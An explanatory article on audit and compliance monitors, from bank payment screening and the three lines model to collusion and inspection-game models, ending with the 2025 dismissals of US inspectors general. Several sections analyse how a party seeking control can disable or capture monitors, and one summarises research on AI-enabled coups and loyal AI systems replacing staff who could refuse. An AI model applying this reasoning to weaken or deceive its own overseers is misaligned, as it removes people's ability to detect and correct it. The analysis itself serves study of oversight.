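# Audit and compliance monitors in large automated systems: what they do, and why those seeking control often target them first

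## What are audit and compliance monitors, and what do they do?

Audit and compliance monitors are the people, offices and programs whose job is to detect and report errors or breaches in a system that others run. A bank has compliance staff and internal auditors. A benefits agency has inspectors who review old case files, and a company that builds AI models may have software that scans what its models do. Here, "monitor" refers to any of these, and "monitored party" refers to whoever runs or directs the system they watch.

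Monitors matter most in automated systems, where an organisation's software, data and procedures take or carry out decisions at scale with little human review of each one. A clerk who handles fifty payments a day may notice an odd one, but software that handles a million will stop only those that somebody wrote a rule for, so the organisation adds a separate layer of monitoring. People often claim that anyone who wants unchecked power over a system will target its monitors first. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what monitors can do and how easily they stop doing it.

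Banks' screening of payments is one example. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank that finds signs of money laundering to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. No bank has enough staff to read every payment, so software checks payments against rules about amounts, destinations and the pattern of earlier transfers. When a payment matches a rule, the software raises an alarm and employees investigate. Here the payment network is the automated system, and the screening software and the employees are the monitors.

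The word "control" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in this subject. Auditors use it for a procedure or device that prevents or detects error. The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), published by the international Institute of Internal Auditors, defines it very broadly as "any action taken by management, the board, and other parties to manage risk" and make the organisation more likely to reach its goals. Examples include a spending limit and a second signature on a large transfer. Taking control of a bank, however, means gaining the power to direct it without effective checks, and someone may do this by weakening the bank's controls. "Safeguard" is a clearer word for the auditors' sense because it avoids this confusion.

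### The three lines

Many large organisations sort their monitors using the three lines model. The first line is management, which in the bank means the payments department. It runs the payments and owns the risks that come with them. The second line consists of specialists in compliance, risk and security, who advise, watch and challenge the first. In the bank, they include the compliance staff who write the screening rules and read the alarms. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board and tests whether the other two lines do their work. An auditor might check a sample of old payments to find out whether the screening caught the bad ones.

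The lines are roles, not departments, and the IIA's 2020 position paper on the model allowed one team to hold two of them. The paper described the second line as "never fully independent from management", regardless of whom it reports to, because its advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a refreshed model replaced the paper on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new version keeps the core structure and discusses accountability and independence at greater length.

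Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, complains that the updated description of the second line (expertise, support, monitoring and challenge) also fits the finance department, production supervisors and much of the rest of a company. The 2013 version at least gave examples, such as inspection, quality and compliance. Marks would limit the second line to people who check things and report to management. The definition matters because a company that can't say which employees are monitors is unlikely to notice when one of them becomes an ordinary part of operations.

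The drift is already visible. Internal Auditor's *The three lines intertwined* describes second-line testers who work inside operating teams, and other second-line groups that have come to resemble audit departments. *Unpicking the three lines*, from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, adds that second-line compliance checks now often run automatically and continuously alongside the first line, as the bank's payment screening does.

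Marks also recalls IIA leaders telling him in 2013 that they meant the model to explain internal audit's relationships with everyone else, not to be a framework for organisations to adopt, but organisations adopted it anyway. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed the model. It also cites a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which the figure was 88% overall and 96% for financial institutions.

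Schuett looked for high-quality studies showing that the model reduces risk and found none. The existing evidence concerns only internal audit, and some of it is weak. For example, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this finding is about perceived rather than actual risk. Schuett also reports two criticisms of the model. When there are several layers of oversight, the people in each may assume that another layer is doing the checking. The second line may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

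### Who reports to whom

Other monitors come from outside the organisation and are not part of the three lines. An external auditor is an independent firm that examines a company's accounts, and the safeguards behind them, for shareholders and others who rely on them. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its internal systems or staff. The term is used mostly about AI developers, which already commission outside tests of particular model capabilities. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) name METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as evaluators, and propose an internal audit function to cover the rest of the organisation.

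Types of monitor differ in who receives their findings, how much they can see and what they can require others to do. These powers vary by country and contract, so the table shows the usual arrangement.

| Monitor | Reports to | Sees | May order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance function | Senior management, often with a line to the board as well | Daily operations, alarms, customer files | Some decisions that the law reserves to it; otherwise it advises |
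| Internal audit | The board, with management handling the administration | Whatever the board's mandate opens, usually by sample and at intervals | Nothing; it escalates |
| External auditor | Shareholders and the board's audit committee | Accounts and related safeguards for the period under audit | Nothing, though it can refuse a clean opinion |
| Embedded assessor | Its own organisation and anyone else the agreement names | The systems and staff that the agreement opens | Nothing, unless the agreement grants it |
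| Monitoring software | Whoever receives its alarms, usually compliance | Only the data streams that someone has connected | An automatic hold on a payment, if its owners have switched that on |

The right-hand column is mostly empty because monitors find and report problems but seldom have the power to fix them. The compliance officer in an American bank is a partial exception. *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?* (Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda, 2021) explains that when the business side knows the customer and thinks a suspicious activity report is unnecessary, but the officer in charge of Bank Secrecy Act compliance disagrees, the officer decides. It ties that power to the officer's need to act with authority and independence. The officer can use it to report to the authorities, but not to run the payments department.

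Government bank examiners are also monitors, but they differ from the others because their agencies can impose penalties. They examine a bank only periodically, however, and rely on work the bank's own monitors have already done.

### Independence

The IIA's current Standards, in use since early 2025 according to the IIA's *CAE Bulletin* (2026), define independence as "freedom from conditions that may impair the ability of the internal audit function" to do its work without bias. Independence in this sense describes the audit office and its position. The IIA uses "objectivity" for the unbiased attitude of an individual auditor. A scrupulous auditor in a badly placed office has objectivity without independence, and may write honest reports that have no effect.

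The definition says little until one knows which conditions impair, and here the Standards are concrete. Independence may suffer when:

- the head of internal audit has no direct contact with the board;
- management tries to narrow the agreed scope of an audit;
- management tries to restrict access to data, records, people or premises;
- management presses auditors to suppress or change findings;
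- the budget falls so low that the auditors cannot do their job;
- auditors examine an area that their own head runs or strongly influences;
- auditors examine an area under the executive to whom their head reports for administrative purposes, as when the head of audit reports to the finance chief and audits the treasury.

A monitored party can do most of these things to a monitor without removing it. For monitors in general, independence means the freedom to choose what to examine, to see the evidence, and to report it without interference or penalty.

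The IIA relies on the board to protect that freedom. The board should authorise the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, approve the audit budget and meet the head without executives in the room. The head must confirm to the board at least once a year that the function is still independent, and must report any incident that may have impaired its independence. If the head temporarily runs another part of the business, an outside party must oversee audits of that part during the assignment and for twelve months afterwards.

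These safeguards protect against management, but much less against someone who also controls the board. Where an organisation has no board or similar body, the IIA's glossary defines "board" as whoever governs at the highest level, and its examples include the head of the organisation. Where the head fills that role, the internal auditor answers to someone whose own conduct may need auditing. The IIA requires the head of audit to document a governing structure that limits independence, but it is a professional association, and its documents cannot change who holds power in a firm or a ministry.

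### From coverage to correction

A monitor's work has five steps, illustrated here with figures invented for easy arithmetic. A bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a month, of which 100 are illicit.

**Coverage** is the share of activity that the monitor can see. The bank's software screens 80% of payments, and the other 20% pass through an older channel that isn't connected to it. If illicit payments are as common there as elsewhere, 20 of the 100 illicit payments are never checked. Real gaps can be much wider. CliftonLarsonAllen (2018), an accounting firm, quotes a 2010 American penalty order against Pamrapo Savings Bank, whose only monitoring was a weekly look at large cash transactions. The far larger screening failure at TD Bank was also one of coverage. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) describes AI tools that can help find such gaps by tracking which risks an organisation's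 safeguards cover and sending alerts about those that nobody is watching.

In the next step, **detection**, the rules flag 72 of the 80 illicit payments they screen (90%). They also wrongly flag about 8,000 of the 799,920 lawful payments on the same channels (1%).

**Review** means that a person opens the alarm and judges it. Staff review a quarter of the alarms, about 2,000, of which 18 are true. We assume, generously, that they recognise every illicit payment whose alarm they open. CliftonLarsonAllen quotes another order about a bank whose review department was so short-staffed that thousands of alarms went unprocessed, while staff often cleared the others without adequate review.

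**Escalation** means passing a finding to someone with the authority to act on it. In the example, the reviewers pass on all 18. An IIA standard sets the route for internal auditors. When the head of audit concludes that managers have accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates, the head must raise it with senior management and then, if nothing changes, with the board. The head is not responsible for resolving the risk.

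The last step, **correction**, is usually up to the party being monitored. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2005), which sets international guidance for bank regulators, expects supervisors to satisfy themselves that management takes corrective action when compliance fails. In the example, managers act on two thirds of the findings, or 12.

| Step | Rate | Illicit payments still in the chain | Where the others went | One way to disable the step |
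|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 80 | 20 unscreened | Exempt a channel from screening |
| Detection | 90% | 72 | 8 unflagged | Loosen the rules |
| Review | 25% | 18 | 54 unopened | Cut the reviewers |
| Escalation | 100% | 18 | None | Make reviewers report to the manager concerned |
| Correction | about 67% | 12 | 6 ignored | Accept the risk and do nothing |

Multiplying the rates gives 100 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 1 × ⅔ = 12. If any of the five rates is zero, the product is zero however well the other steps run, so someone who wants to disable the monitor needs to stop only one step. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual used by American bank examiners, divides suspicious-activity monitoring slightly differently, into raising alerts, managing them, deciding whether to file a report, filing it, and monitoring activity that continues. It treats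 these five steps as interdependent and warns that a breakdown in any of them can harm reporting.

Multiplication alone does not predict the effect of partial damage, because staff have time to open about 2,000 alarms, currently a quarter of the total, rather than a fixed share. If coverage is halved to 40%, the alarms halve too, so the same staff open half of them and still find 18 illicit payments. If coverage is extended to every payment without adding reviewers, they again find 18. If the false-alarm rate is cut tenfold, only about 870 alarms remain, so staff can open them all and pass on 72 findings instead of 18. Review is the bottleneck in this bank, and spending elsewhere achieves little until that bottleneck is eased.

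That calculation assumes that launderers do not know which channels the monitor covers. A launderer who does know will send everything through the old channel, and the monitor will catch nothing even though its rates have not changed. The 80% coverage therefore protects much less against an insider than against a stranger.

Of roughly 8,070 alarms, only 72 are true. About 99% are therefore false, even though the monitor is working as intended, because illicit payments are rare. When one payment in every 10,000 is illicit, even a 1% error rate on lawful payments produces over a hundred false alarms for each true one. More sensitive rules would hardly help. If the software flagged every illicit payment it screened, the true alarms would rise from 72 to 80, and about 99% of all alarms would still be false.

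This makes a monitor hard to judge from outside. A reviewer who closed every alarm unread would be right 99 times in 100. A manager who says that the screening wastes staff time and annoys honest customers is telling the truth, but a manager who wanted to stop it from detecting wrongdoing would say the same. Attacks on different steps also leave different traces. Loosening the rules or dropping a channel removes alarms, so the monthly figures look better. Sacking reviewers leaves a backlog that an auditor can count, and suppressing a finding may still leave the finding in a file.

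### Deterrence, records and assurance

Part of a monitor's value lies in the payments people never attempt because they expect it to catch them. This bank catches only 12 illicit payments in 100, but a launderer who sends ten runs about a 72% risk that the bank acts on at least one of them, provided that each payment faces the same odds independently of the others. The deterrent depends on what people believe about the monitor, though, and they may overestimate or underestimate its true catch rate. A blind spot removes the deterrent for everyone who knows about it.

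Monitors also leave a record. The 54 true alarms that nobody opened remain in the bank's log, the stored record of what the system and its users did, and an investigator who has a name can look them up two years later. Staff decisions are also recorded, though often briefly. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) reports that American regulators expect a short statement of the bank's decision to be enough in most cases, with fuller notes for complex ones. A short statement may tell a later investigator little about why someone let a payment through. A log helps an inquiry only if the people under investigation could not edit it.

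The remaining role is assurance, which auditors understand as a statement meant to raise other people's confidence that an organisation's safeguards work. Directors cannot inspect the screening rules themselves, and depositors and the public are further away still, so they rely on someone who has looked. Confidence of this kind is only as good as the coverage behind it. American examiners may decide to rely on a bank's audit of its cash-transaction reports and yet decline to rely on its audit of suspicious-activity monitoring because the auditors tested too little of it, an example that OCC (2025), guidance from the regulator of national banks, gives. (Examiners often call this kind of audit "independent testing"; a manual from the Florida Office of Financial Regulation (2021) treats the two terms as synonyms.)

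A bank's internal audits also affect how closely outside examiners check it. The FFIEC manual lists the quality and extent of the bank's own audit review among the factors that should determine how many accounts examiners sample. A thorough audit can reasonably justify a lighter examination. But if an audit only looks thorough, examiners may still sample fewer accounts, and so see less of a bank whose internal monitor has stopped working.

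## Why would someone seeking control of a system start with its monitors?

Taking control of an automated system usually takes many acts, and a working monitor has a chance to catch each one. Someone who disables the monitor first takes one large risk and then many small ones, instead of a moderate risk with each act. Whether this lowers the total risk depends mostly on how hard the monitor is to disable and how many acts will follow.

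### The price of silence

Economists describe the problem as a chain of three parties: an owner who cannot see what goes on, a monitored party who can, and a monitor whom the owner pays to look. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions inside such a chain can greatly damage an organisation's efficiency, because they may considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication. The relevant coalition here is between the monitor and the monitored party.

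Tirole's theory is more elaborate, but a simple condition in its spirit gives the main idea. Suppose the monitor has found something. Reporting it brings a reward *r*, which may be a bonus, a promotion or a clear conscience. The monitored party would lose *L* if the finding came out, so it would pay up to *L* for silence. Bribes are awkward to pay, however, and only a share *k* of their value reaches the monitor. Reporting also exposes the monitor to retaliation at an expected cost *d*. The monitor reports if

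r ≥ kL + d.

If *L* = 100, *k* = 0.3 and *r* = 40, the best possible bribe is worth 30 to the monitor, so the monitor reports only if *d* is at most 10.

With these figures, bribery alone is not worthwhile for the monitored party, because it would have to spend more than 133 (40 divided by 0.3) to outweigh the reward and avoid a loss of 100. Threats reduce the bribe needed. If retaliation would cost the monitor 25, a bribe worth just over 15 to the monitor is enough, and the monitored party can deliver that for about 50. If retaliation would cost the monitor more than 40, no bribe is needed. A manager who controls the monitor's pay and career therefore has little need of bribery. But the threat has to be believable, and a manager whom the report would bring down may be unable to retaliate afterwards, which lowers *d*.

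Punishing the monitored party more harshly can make collusion more expensive to prevent, because it raises the bribe that party may offer. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows this in a model where shareholders use an auditor's reports to set the terms for a better-informed manager, and the auditing is imperfect enough for the auditor and manager to collude. In the condition above, doubling *L* to 200 makes the best bribe worth 60, so a reward of 40 no longer secures a report even if nobody threatens the monitor. Someone trying to take control may lose everything if exposed, so *L* is very large compared with ordinary rewards for honesty, and the bribe is limited only by what that person can pay or credibly promise.

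Kofman and Lawarrée also considered adding a second auditor. They assumed that internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money but never collude, and found that the owner's best contract may involve sending in external auditors at random. The simple condition gives one reason why occasional visits could help. If an outsider will uncover the problem anyway one time in four, the monitor's silence is worth at most 75 to the monitored party. The best bribe falls to 22.5, and the monitor keeps reporting until the expected loss from retaliation exceeds 17.5 instead of 10. However, the model assumes that external auditors never collude, and real ones may take bribes too.

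Owners may decide that full protection against collusion is not worth the money. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) presents a later model in which some auditors are honest, others are not, and the owner cannot tell them apart. To deter collusion, the owner must reward all of them for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. The owner can instead allow some collusion and accept weaker deterrence. So a monitor may be easy to corrupt even before anyone attacks it, because its owner made a reasonable decision about costs.

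The monitored party can also bribe the monitor before it has found anything, so that it stops looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this earlier bargain. Suppose that a check takes effort that the monitor values at 3 and turns up evidence one time in five. Leaving retaliation aside, and with a reward of 40 for reporting a finding, looking is worth 0.2 × 40 − 3 = 5 to the monitor. The monitored party faces an expected loss of 20, so it can offer a payment worth up to 6 to the monitor, which does better to accept. The same monitor would report evidence it had already found, because the reward of 40 exceeds the best bribe of 30.

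An early approach can therefore succeed where a late one fails, and it leaves no finding to suppress. The difference arises because checking takes effort. If a check cost the monitor less than 2, looking would be worth more than 6 and the bargain would fail. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel's conclusion that the owner can ignore the early kind of collusion when monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost.

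### How much detection is enough?

The incentive to weaken a monitor exists even without bribery, as in the inspection game, a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party obeys rules it has some reason to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these models to the arms control problems of the 1960s and surveys their later use in fields such as auditing and environmental surveillance. According to the survey, the problem is a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal what it has done.

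A basic version appears in Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. Let *G* be the monitored party's gain from a violation that nobody detects and *P* its loss from one that the inspector detects, and count obedience as zero. If the probability of detection is *D*, a violation is worth (1 − D)G − DP on average. Obedience is the better choice when

D > G / (G + P).

If the gain and the penalty are equal, detection must be more likely than not. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the inspector must catch more than 90% of violations.

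Control of a whole system is a large gain, and whoever wins it may be able to remove the people who would have imposed the penalty. Deterring them then requires nearly certain detection, which few monitors can provide (the bank in the earlier example acted on 12 of every 100 illicit payments). Moderate damage to a monitor can also be enough to end deterrence, because it only has to push the detection rate below the threshold at which violation becomes profitable. If the gain and penalty are equal, cutting the detection rate from 55% to 45% does this for a party that would otherwise have obeyed.

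*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) examines how the number of inspections matters when violations can be repeated. The game runs over *n* periods, and the inspector has *m* inspections to use. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect, and the other party, who can count the inspector's visits, decides whether to violate. An inspection during a violation always catches it and ends the game. If there is no inspection, the inspector doesn't see the violation and the violator keeps the gain.

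Suppose that each success brings the violator 1, getting caught costs 1, and the violator may try in every period. If both sides play as well as they can, von Stengel's formula for the violator's expected gain becomes

C(n, m+1) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. Over ten periods, the violator expects to gain 10 if there are no inspections. One inspection reduces that to 45/11, or about 4.1. A second reduces it to about 2.1 and a third to about 1.2.

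Removing the only inspection is therefore worth almost 6 to the violator, while going from three inspections to two is worth less than 1. One inspection has such a large effect because the violator cannot tell when it will come. In the first of the ten periods, the inspector has only a 1 in 11 chance of using it. On these assumptions, someone who only trims a monitor's budget gains little and has a strong reason to keep cutting until no inspections are left.

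Von Stengel also considers an inspector who commits in advance to a randomised schedule. The other party then obeys while inspections remain and violates only after they run out. But the inspections in his game run out by themselves, and the violator has no way to attack the inspector.

### One large risk or many moderate ones?

A separate calculation, with invented figures, can include such an attack. Suppose that someone needs *n* acts to take control and that the monitor catches each with probability *p*. The chance of getting through them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Alternatively, the person tries to disable the monitor first. Somebody catches that attempt with probability *q*, but if it succeeds, each later act runs only a smaller risk *p′* of discovery by other means. Starting with the monitor gives better odds when

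(1 − q)(1 − p′)ⁿ > (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses p = 20% and p′ = 2%, with two values of *q*. It gives the chance of escaping detection throughout.

| Acts needed | Leave the monitor alone | Disable it first, q = 40% | Disable it first, q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 58.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 56.5% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 49.0% | 8.2% |
| 12 | 6.9% | 47.1% | 7.8% |

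If disabling the monitor carries a 40% risk of getting caught, doing it first improves the chance of escape for anyone planning three or more acts. For ten acts, the chance rises from 11% to 49%. For a single theft, it is safer to leave the monitor alone. If the risk is 90%, disabling the monitor first helps only from twelve acts on. By then the chance of getting caught is over 90% either way, so the sensible choice is not to try.

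"Caught" has to mean "stopped" here, because even an open attack can have a low *q* if nobody who sees it has the power to undo it. For example, a president who dismisses an inspector general, the in-house watchdog of an American federal agency, does so in public, so *q* is the chance that someone reverses the dismissal.

The calculation also treats the acts as independent. If they are very similar, a monitor that misses the first may miss all the others. In the extreme case, the chance of getting past the monitor stays at 80% however many acts there are, so an attack on it with a 40% risk never improves the odds. But some monitors combine small findings, so each act makes the next easier to catch. An early attack is then more attractive than the table shows.

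Large organisations also usually have more than one monitor. Suppose two monitors each independently catch 20% of acts, and the person needs ten acts. Disabling one monitor leaves about a 5% chance of going uncaught. Disabling both, with a 40% risk of being caught each time, leaves about a 29% chance, compared with 49% when there is only one monitor to disable. The chance falls further if each monitor also watches for interference with the other, because *q* then rises.

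The assumption that matters most for the order of targets is that detection ends the attempt. Monitors often open an inquiry first, which gives the person under suspicion time to react. Suppose this person leaves the monitor alone and tries to disable it only if it notices something. Suppose too that the attempt still has a 60% chance of success and that the act which raised suspicion still takes effect. The chance of getting through ten acts is then

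0.8¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.6 × (0.98¹⁰ − 0.8¹⁰) / 0.18 ≈ 0.58.

The first term covers the case where the monitor detects nothing. The second sums the cases where the monitor first detects something at one of the ten acts, the attack on the monitor succeeds, and the remaining acts carry the lower risk.

Waiting therefore gives a 58% chance of success, compared with 49% for starting with the monitor, because it avoids attacking a monitor that might never have noticed anything. An early attack is better only if a finding makes the monitor much harder to disable. With these figures, the chance of disabling it would have to fall from 60% to below about 49%. That could easily happen, since dismissing an auditor in the middle of an inquiry looks worse than dismissing one beforehand, but this calculation can't show whether it would.

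### Convenient targets

Monitors are also attractive targets because there are usually far fewer of them than operating staff, so somebody can weaken them with a handful of dismissals or transfers. Their absence also does no visible harm at first. Customers notice the same morning if a bank's payments staff stop work, but if the people who review alarms stop, payments go through as before, perhaps faster, and the losses may not come to light for years.

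Many monitors also have unusually wide access. An internal auditor may be entitled to open records in every department, while a manager can open only their own department's. A captured monitor, one that remains in place but serves the party it is supposed to monitor, is therefore valuable because whoever controls it gains some of that access.

A captured monitor can also issue a clean report. Suppose directors think there is a 10% chance that something is seriously wrong, and believe their auditor would find 80% of such problems and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, they should put the chance at about 2% (0.02 divided by 0.92). If the auditor has been captured, the report contains no information, but directors who don't know this will lower their estimate just as much. Without a report, their estimate would stay at 10%, or rise if they wondered why the report was missing.

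Someone seeking control of a system has reason to capture its monitor rather than abolish it, since abolishing it would mean losing the monitor's access and its clean reports. So even if monitors are targeted early, they may stay in place, and a count of dismissals would miss any that had been captured.

### When fewer people can refuse

Formal monitors are not the only check on someone seeking control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, begin from the observation that even dictators rely on other people to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse or report. They mention soldiers who would not help with coups, corporate whistleblowers, and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, in which senior American officials refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. (Another official then carried it out.)

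The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check by making it possible to replace staff with systems loyal to one person or a small group. This could happen without anyone intending it, because competition pushes companies and armed forces to automate, and leaders have everyday reasons to prefer systems that follow their instructions. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI developer replaces its senior engineers with a system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out legal but unethical instructions that an engineer might have refused.

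Davidson and colleagues say this danger depends on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and on its use in important institutions. They do not expect AI systems to obey leaders slavishly by default, because there will probably be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms, especially in government and the armed forces. They worry that this pressure may fail, particularly in a crisis, or that a leader's orders may conflict with the law without clear guidance on which comes first.

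If the argument is right, formal monitors have to detect more of the improper acts themselves. In another invented example, fifty employees learn of each improper act, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. At least one employee reports a given act about 64% of the time. Someone who needs ten such acts has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that no employee reports any of them, so disabling the formal monitor would help very little.

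If automation leaves only five employees who would know about a given act, together they report it about 10% of the time, and someone who needs ten acts has a 36% chance of going unreported. A formal monitor that catches 20% of acts cuts the chance of escaping detection to about 4%. The monitor catches the same share of acts as before, but it now accounts for most of the chance of detection. Real colleagues share fears and loyalties, so they do not decide independently, and fifty of them protect an organisation less well than this calculation implies.

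Automated staff could also refuse some requests. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set rules against AI systems assisting with coups, and to have AI research systems refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models. But a leader who controls the instructions could change them for every copy of a system at once, whereas they would have to win over or replace human staff one by one.

Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge "a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations" on the way to power. They still expect the mitigations to help, partly because a leader cannot remove some of them alone, such as government oversight. Leaders may also think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, which safeguards can prevent from arising. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible power-seekers start out wanting much less power. Such a person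 might weaken a monitor for some ordinary reason and only later notice that this has made it easier to seize power.

### Ordinary reasons for weakening a monitor

The most common-sense reason is to save money. Avenhaus cites a 1997 complaint by Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus's model of ticket inspection has an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone. The share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% dodge the fare. The average check then brings in 1.50 in fines, the same as its cost.

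If more passengers paid than this, the inspectors would run at a loss. If inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and there would be no fines. A monitor that deters well can therefore look like a waste of money, because the income from fines doesn't include the fares people pay for fear of an inspection. According to Avenhaus, though, the Munich shortfall arose because regular fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, and because the inspectors took too little account of how much passengers' travel habits vary. Under either explanation, the treasurer had a reason to complain that was unrelated to avoiding fares.

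People can also honestly disagree about how useful a monitor is. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both sides of an inspection benefit from avoiding false alarms. A manager who asks for fewer alarms may have a good way to improve the monitor, as the bank example showed.

New leaders often want people they trust around them, and one who replaces the head of compliance may have no other motive. Davidson and colleagues allow that the same may be true of leaders who want loyal AI systems. The replacement can still do harm, because a compliance chief who owes the job to the person under scrutiny has more to lose by reporting, which raises *d* in the reporting condition.

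Because these ordinary reasons are common, an attack on a monitor is weak evidence of a plan to take control, even if most people who seek control attack monitors. Suppose that 1 leader in 100 seeks unchecked power and that 80% of those weaken their monitors, compared with 20% of the rest. Then only about 4% of the leaders who weaken their monitors are seeking unchecked power. That is about four times the rate among leaders in general, but the other 96% have some other reason.

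Some details help distinguish an attempt to gain control from ordinary reasons for changing a monitor. A cost-cutter usually trims other departments too and can show what the cuts saved. Someone who sincerely thinks a monitor is poor should be willing to test it with planted cases and should want a better replacement. A leader who only wants trusted staff can replace the people without changing the office's budget, access or reporting line to the board. Someone seeking control could imitate any of these people, but may still be caught by a monitor that keeps its access and passes its tests.

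## Are monitors removed first, or only after they find something?

On the invented figures above, someone who wanted to disable a monitor did better to wait until it found something, unless a finding would make it much harder to disable. Dates from real cases show whether people acted before or after a finding, but not why.

### Seventeen inspectors in one evening

The American government has more than 70 inspectors general, who audit its agencies from within and investigate fraud and misconduct. The president appoints about half of them and agency heads appoint the rest, according to *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The report is fiercely critical of President Trump, but it is useful for its dates.

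Late on Friday 24 January 2025, four days after Trump's second term began, the White House personnel office sent 17 inspectors general the same two-sentence email, dismissing them immediately "due to changing priorities". Grassley and Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, put the number of offices at 18 in their letter of protest. Agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*. Trump said of the inspectors, "They're not my people," and called the dismissals "a very common thing to do".

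The administration was four days old and nobody had had time to report on it, so this is a very clear example of early removal. But *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, from another advocacy group, American Oversight, lists several inspectors whose offices had already looked into companies belonging to Elon Musk, whom Trump had put in charge of a cost-cutting team called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The Defense Department's inspector had opened a review of SpaceX in late 2024, and the Agriculture Department's had begun an investigation of Neuralink in 2022. Christi Grimm, the inspector at Health and Human Services, had annoyed Trump in 2020 with a report on shortages of pandemic supplies, and he had moved to replace her then. Her dismissal in 2025 therefore came five years after a finding about his first administration.

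These links probably explain less than they seem to. The Defense inspector's office alone had nearly 1,900 staff in 2024, and an office that size will usually have an open inquiry that involves a friend of the president. The links also can't explain why 17 people were removed on the same evening.

The president can remove an inspector general but must tell Congress 30 days beforehand. Since 2022 the notice has had to contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". Under the older, looser wording, at least one court had let a president say only that he had lost confidence in the inspector, according to a briefing from Congress's research staff (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Congress received neither notice nor reasons for the removals in January 2025.

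Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued on 12 February. The government replied that the statute did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* reports that the government also argued such limits conflict with the president's constitutional power to dismiss executive branch officials. Eric Soskin, the dismissed Transportation Department inspector, agreed in a brief filed through the conservative group America First Legal, which argued that presidential appointees can be dismissed at will by default and that the Supreme Court's few exceptions do not cover inspectors general.

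On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that President Trump had violated the Inspector General Act when he fired eight inspectors general. She called the violation "obvious" but declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that they had not shown irreparable harm, because the president could send Congress a proper notice and dismiss them again a month later (CBS News, *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*). She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

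The Supreme Court (2026) decided that case on 29 June and reversed the judgment in the commissioner's favour. The decision allows the president to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies, but its effect on officials further down is less clear. An older precedent lets Congress limit the removal of "inferior officers", who exercise significant authority under a more senior official, and Lawfare describes its survival as an open question. In October 2026 a judge in New York held, in the case of a dismissed prosecutor, that *Slaughter* does not apply to inferior officers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*. Inspectors general could benefit from that reading, since they work under the general supervision of an agency head. Their own suit is unfinished. On 20 July 2026, almost 18 months after the dismissals, Reyes told both sides to prepare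 for motions that could settle it without a trial, and to arrange a conference for the week of 24 August. The inspectors had by then obtained a ruling that the president broke the law, but no remedy.

The dismissals were public and a court called them unlawful, but the risk of reversal, the factor that mattered in the earlier calculation, turned out to be close to zero.

### Removals that followed a report

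Paul Martin, the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, was not among the inspectors general Trump dismissed on 24 January. On 10 February his office published a notice about $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid that the agency had committed but not yet paid out. The office warned that the new administration's staff cuts and payment freeze had undermined the vetting of organisations that receive the money and outside monitoring of how they use it. Trump dismissed Martin the next day without giving a reason.

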